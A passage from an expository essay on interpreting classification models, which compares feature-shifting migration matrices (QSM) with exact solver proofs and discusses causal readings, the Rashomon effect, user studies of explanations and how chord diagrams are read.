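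The running times in the table can't be used to estimate how long these searches would take. Each unit in a typical network is either on or off, depending on the input. When all the feature values are fixed, as they are for a single data point, the solver can compute the state of every unit directly. When the features are free to vary, 200 units have up to $2^{200}$ combinations of states, about $10^{60}$. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units. The digit network would also need 45 such searches, one for each pair of classes.

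A search over all permitted values may find that two classes touch only at combinations that cannot occur, such as two goals from one shot on target. Exact methods have an advantage over QSM here because the analyst can add "goals cannot exceed shots on target" as another condition and search again. Strong correlations are harder to express, but they can also be added as conditions. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the condition $|x_1 - 0.9\,x_2| \le 1.31$ would keep $x_1$ within three conditional standard deviations of its expected value given $x_2$. If the conditions wrongly exclude some real cases, the proof does not cover them.

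Unlike QSM, exact methods are not model-agnostic. A solver needs the network's learned parameters, so a customer who can only send inputs to a company's classifier cannot use one. Each proof applies to one version of the model, so a retrained model needs a new proof. If the solver uses exact arithmetic, its proof may not hold for the network in use very close to a boundary, because that network rounds its numbers.

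## What the map says about the world and to the people who use it

A migration matrix and a proof that two class regions touch both describe a fitted model, but the physician in the pain example wants to know about patients, specifically whether exercise that raises their heart rate, x1, will ease their pain. For the patient at (0.25, 0.9), the predicted class changes from medium to high pain when x1 rises by 0.1. One could make three different claims about this patient.

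- Edited input: if someone changes this patient's x1 to 0.35 in the computer, the model predicts high pain.
- Similar patients: most real patients with x1 near 0.35 and x2 near 0.9 are in high pain.
- Treatment: raising this patient's heart rate by that amount would put the patient in high pain.

QSM supports only the claim about the edited input, which can be established by running the model twice. The claim about similar patients also requires true labels. With 2,500 evenly spread patients, about 25 lie within 0.05 of (0.35, 0.9) on both features, so an analyst could look up how much pain they reported. Even if all 25 were in high pain, the claim about treatment could still be false, because the pain may be making their hearts beat faster.

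*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates this problem with students' grades. If an extra hour of study raises a student's grade, a teacher can use grades to estimate how long each student studied. But giving a student more points does not change the hours already spent. Similarly, a model may predict pain from heart rate even if changing the heart rate would not change the pain.

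In a medical case that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because the hospital sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they received better care. If an analyst switched "asthma" from yes to no for these patients, some predictions might change from low to high risk. That change would be correct for the model and probably for similar patients, but it would not show that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

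Gerharz and colleagues do not always distinguish these claims. They write that after a rise in x1 "some medium pain patients get better and move to the no pain category", although only the predictions have changed. Elsewhere they say clearly that the method describes only the underlying model.

A QSM result is causal in the narrow sense that the edit causes the new output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) treats a model's prediction as a variable that features can influence but that cannot influence them. This does not establish whether the features influence the patient's pain.

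### When a causal reading is defensible

Zhao and Hastie say that a causal interpretation requires a model that predicts well, some knowledge of what causes what, and a suitable way to display the model's behaviour. A migration matrix could provide the display. The causal knowledge is much harder to get, and they note that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect it.

That knowledge has to show that the features the analyst leaves unchanged meet Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts.

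1. None of these features is an effect, direct or indirect, of the feature the analyst changes.
2. Together they block every "back-door path" between the changed feature and the outcome. Roughly speaking, such a path runs through a common cause of the two.

A serious injury, for example, could raise both heart rate and pain. If the model has no feature that captures the injury, patients with faster heart rates will tend to be in more pain even if heart rate has no effect on pain.

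When both parts hold, the average outcome after setting the features $x_S$ to chosen values is

$$E[Y \mid do(x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid x_S, x_C]\, dP(x_C),$$

where $x_C$ stands for the unchanged features and "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Zhao and Hastie point out that the right-hand side is also the formula for a partial dependence plot. QSM changes one feature and leaves the others alone in the same way, so a causal reading of its results needs the same conditions.

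The criterion fails if x2 responds to the treatment. Suppose x2 is body temperature and exercise raises both x1 and x2 by 0.1. This completely changes the result in the adapted pain model.

| Change in predicted pain | Only x1 rises | x2 rises too |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a better prediction | 75 | 50 |
| Patients with a worse prediction | 75 | 450 |

The column for x1 alone corresponds to a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing one variable while holding fixed the variables that respond to it. The physician needs the total effect, which includes how x2 responds to x1.

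In the Boston housing data, Zhao and Hastie found that houses far from the city's employment centres tended to be more expensive, possibly because central districts had disadvantages such as more crime. But when they varied only the distance, a random forest predicted higher prices close to the centres, although the effect was substantial only at very short distances.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) offers a remedy. It states that partial dependence plots show only a direct effect, with the other features kept at their values from before the intervention. To show the total effect, the analyst uses a causal model to work out how the other features would respond, then runs the predictive model on the result. One could do the same with QSM by shifting each patient's x2 by its estimated response. Gerharz and colleagues similarly suggest that QSM can help assess a drug, a training method or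 a new law if one can estimate its impact on the features. But knowing these impacts doesn't remove the problem of common causes.

Even if all the conditions hold, the matrix counts changes in patients' predicted class, not changes in their actual pain. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, with 0.8 for the predicted class and 0.1 for each of the others. Of the 75 patients who move from medium to high pain in the matrix, about 8 would already have been in high pain before the treatment and 60 would be afterwards, so the expected increase in patients with high pain is about 53.

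Zhao and Hastie conclude that plots of this kind can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. The same standard seems right for the physician. A migration matrix could be a reason to run a trial of exercise, or to look separately at the patients in that trial with a high x2, but the physician should not use it to choose the treatment.

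### Equally accurate models with different maps

Two classes may also be neighbours in one model but not in another. In the earlier example with two strongly correlated features, two models agreed on nearly every real case, but the same shift changed 125 predictions in one and none in the other. Researchers call the existence of many different models with similar performance the Rashomon effect.

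Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) measured it on three small datasets in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*. They tested 100 small neural networks, kept those that performed about as well as the average, and grouped them by which features mattered most to each network. They measured importance in two ways, from the network's weights and from Shapley values (which SHAP estimates).

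| Data | Average accuracy | Groups by weights | Groups by Shapley values | Agreement between the groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 768 patients | 87.9% | 3 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Wheat varieties, 210 seeds | 99.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Adrenal tumours, 235 people | 87.9% | 2 | 3 | 0.07 |

In the last column, 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Networks of similar accuracy fell into groups, but which networks belonged together depended heavily on the measure. Kaden and colleagues also list average rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, apparently between the importance profiles of different networks. If so, the groups are not very far apart. The exact number of groups probably means little.

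The study compares feature importance, not class regions, but the networks' accuracies limit how much their regions can differ where there are data. Two diabetes networks that each classify 87.9% of the 768 patients correctly could disagree about as many as 186 of them. Two wheat networks with 99.7% accuracy could disagree about only one or so of the 210 seeds, but they can still differ in the space between those seeds, where a shifted seed may land.

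Even the direction of an effect can vary with the type of model. Zhao and Hastie fitted three types to data on 398 cars and plotted how predicted fuel economy changed with acceleration. The effect was quite small, and its trend depended on the type.

An analyst can test whether a neighbourhood depends on the particular model by refitting it many times.

1. Draw a random resample of the data, fit a new model to it, and repeat this perhaps 100 times.
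2. Discard any model that is clearly less accurate than the original on data left out of its resample.
3. Apply the same shift to the original data points and run every remaining model on them. The points and their new values stay the same, so any difference comes from the models.
4. For each pair of classes, record how many models show the change and how much the count varies.

For the yeast proteins, 100 models would need 296,800 predictions, which a regression can compute easily. The change from cytoplasm to nucleus depends on a single protein, so it may well disappear in many of the refitted models. The change from nucleus to mitochondria depends on 21 proteins and is more likely to remain.

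Refitting the same type of model will not show which patterns come from the model type. Every multinomial regression of the yeast data would show changes between two locations in only one direction, because its scores are linear. To find out whether the one-way pattern comes from the proteins, the analyst would have to fit a forest or a neural network as well. Refitting also does not establish causes. The asthma pattern would keep appearing because the hospital's policy shaped all the data.

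### Which of the proposed uses hold up

Gerharz and colleagues propose using QSM to anticipate changes in prediction, find an order among classes, and detect a credit-rating model that jumps several grades after a small change.

Shifting features works well for anticipating changes of prediction when the question is about an edited input. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many predictions would change if its heart-rate monitors read slightly too high. The error changes only the recorded heart rate, not the patient or the other features, so the analyst doesn't need a causal diagram. A fixed shift in beats per minute would suit this question better than a shift in ranks, though. Using the method to predict the effects of a drug, a training method or a law is much harder to justify.

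The same kind of test can also show that a prediction was borderline. Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024), in *EXPLORE*, trained a neural network to classify fetal health as normal, suspect or pathological. For one fetus, slightly decreasing the number of the mother's contractions changed the prediction to pathological. A doctor could reasonably take this result as a reason to check the fetus more carefully, but not as evidence that contractions protect it.

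The method is less convincing as a way to find an order among classes. In a flexible model, neighbouring pairs do not establish an order, as the ten-point example showed. A linear model imposes one whether or not the classes have it, as when the yeast regression arranges ten parts of a cell in order along the mit score. Gerharz and colleagues give the example of football, where one might expect faster players to be in higher leagues, with goalkeepers as a possible exception. A flexible model would provide some evidence for this if the predicted league rose step by step with speed for most players and refitted models agreed, but the migration matrix alone would not be enough.

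The credit-rating check is the easiest to defend, because it is used to find faults in the model, not to draw conclusions about countries or companies. As before, the analyst should first confirm that a jump still appears with a smaller shift, and then look at the probabilities, since a tiny change in them can change the predicted class.

| Rating | Probability before the shift | Probability after the shift |
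|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bottom | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The predicted rating falls from the highest to the lowest here, although the probabilities have hardly changed. If the three ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, the average moves only from 1.98 to 2.02. The main problem with this prediction is its uncertainty, which a user who sees only the rating would not know about. Gerharz and colleagues acknowledge that QSM would not show how to fix such a model.

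### Do explanations help people predict a model's behaviour?

One way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict what a model will do before and after they see the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

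In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. About half of the altered cases kept their predicted class, so participants could not do well by always giving the same answer.

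Decision Boundary, the method in the study most similar to QSM, shows a sequence of edits that ends in a case with a different predicted class. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Tabular data, both tests | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
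| Decision Boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype (comparison with a similar known case) | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| All four combined | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Without explanations, participants averaged about 71% accuracy on tabular data and 63% in the counterfactual test. Only LIME on tabular data and the prototypes in the counterfactual test produced clear improvements. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so one might look significant by chance. The intervals are wide enough that Decision Boundary could have raised participants' accuracy by ten points or lowered it.

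In a much larger study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people tried to change predictions themselves, which is closer to what QSM does. The 340 participants, recruited online, worked with neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. They first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, then tried to change it in another 40 by altering one attribute. Some saw a small decision tree that approximated the network, some a list of weights, and some a mixture.

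People given the tree predicted the output correctly in 78.7% of mushroom cases when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they could not. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. The same people had seen the tree in other cases and could try to remember it, so these gains measure the advantage of having it in view. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them.

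Changing the output was harder. On the wine data, participants succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The tree's explicit cut-offs should help with this task, but they only approximate the network's boundaries, so an edit that crosses a cut-off in the tree may not cross a boundary in the network. QSM avoids this problem because it runs the model itself. The comparison with QSM is indirect, though, because the study did not test explanations based on perturbations.

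People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for these tests. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers. On tabular data, they estimated that accuracy changed by between -2.6 and +5.3 points when a rating rose from 4 to 5 out of 7. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactual explanations on qualities such as how satisfying they were. Such ratings measure what people accept as a good explanation, but not whether it helps them predict the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead measures people's accuracy before and after they see an explanation, as Hase and Bansal did, but uses explanations that language models give of their own answers.

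The participants in these studies may also understand explanations better than most users would. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly as many as they kept. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of counterfactual explanations that use intervals, all but three of the 236 participants had a university degree.

Gerharz and colleagues report no user study of QSM. A migration matrix might not do well in a test like Hase and Bansal's. When x1 rises by 0.1 in the adapted pain model, 1,300 of 1,450 medium-pain patients keep their predicted class. Someone with the matrix should therefore always answer "medium pain" for these patients, which is right 90% of the time, but most people without the matrix would give the same answer. If half of the test cases changed class, that answer would be right only half of the time. The matrix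 could not help anyone identify the patients who change class, because it omits their x2 values. A fairer study would have participants estimate results for groups, such as how many medium-pain patients would get a prediction of high pain.

### Reading the chord diagrams

Gerharz and colleagues present their results mainly as chord diagrams. The yeast diagram has ten sections, which is in the range where participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment made fewer reading errors than they did with sixteen. But its smallest changes are nearly invisible. The 1,484 proteins take up 2,968 units of the circle, so the band for the one protein that moves from cytoplasm to nucleus covers about 0.12 degrees, or a tenth of a millimetre on a diagram 10 cm across. Gerharz and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second diagram without the unchanged proteins.

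There is little other evidence on how well people read these diagrams. Wang and colleagues say that how the diagrams' basic design elements affect perception is under-explored. *Evaluating Cognitive Load*, by Moses, Humayoun and colleagues, compared the diagrams with another type of network diagram, using a questionnaire about mental effort. Effort matters, but a reader who finds a diagram easy can still misjudge a band.

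Printing the migration matrix next to the chord diagram would probably help. *Evaluating Perceptually Complementary Views* describes three controlled studies of matrices, node-link diagrams, and the two side by side. Each format suited different tasks. Showing both made people more accurate on some tasks, although they took longer than with the faster format alone. The studies did not include chord diagrams, but the matrix is already available when the diagram is drawn, so including it only takes up space on the page.

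An arrow from "medium pain" to "no pain" looks like a patient recovering. Labelling both ends "predicted" would make it harder to mistake a changed prediction for a successful treatment.
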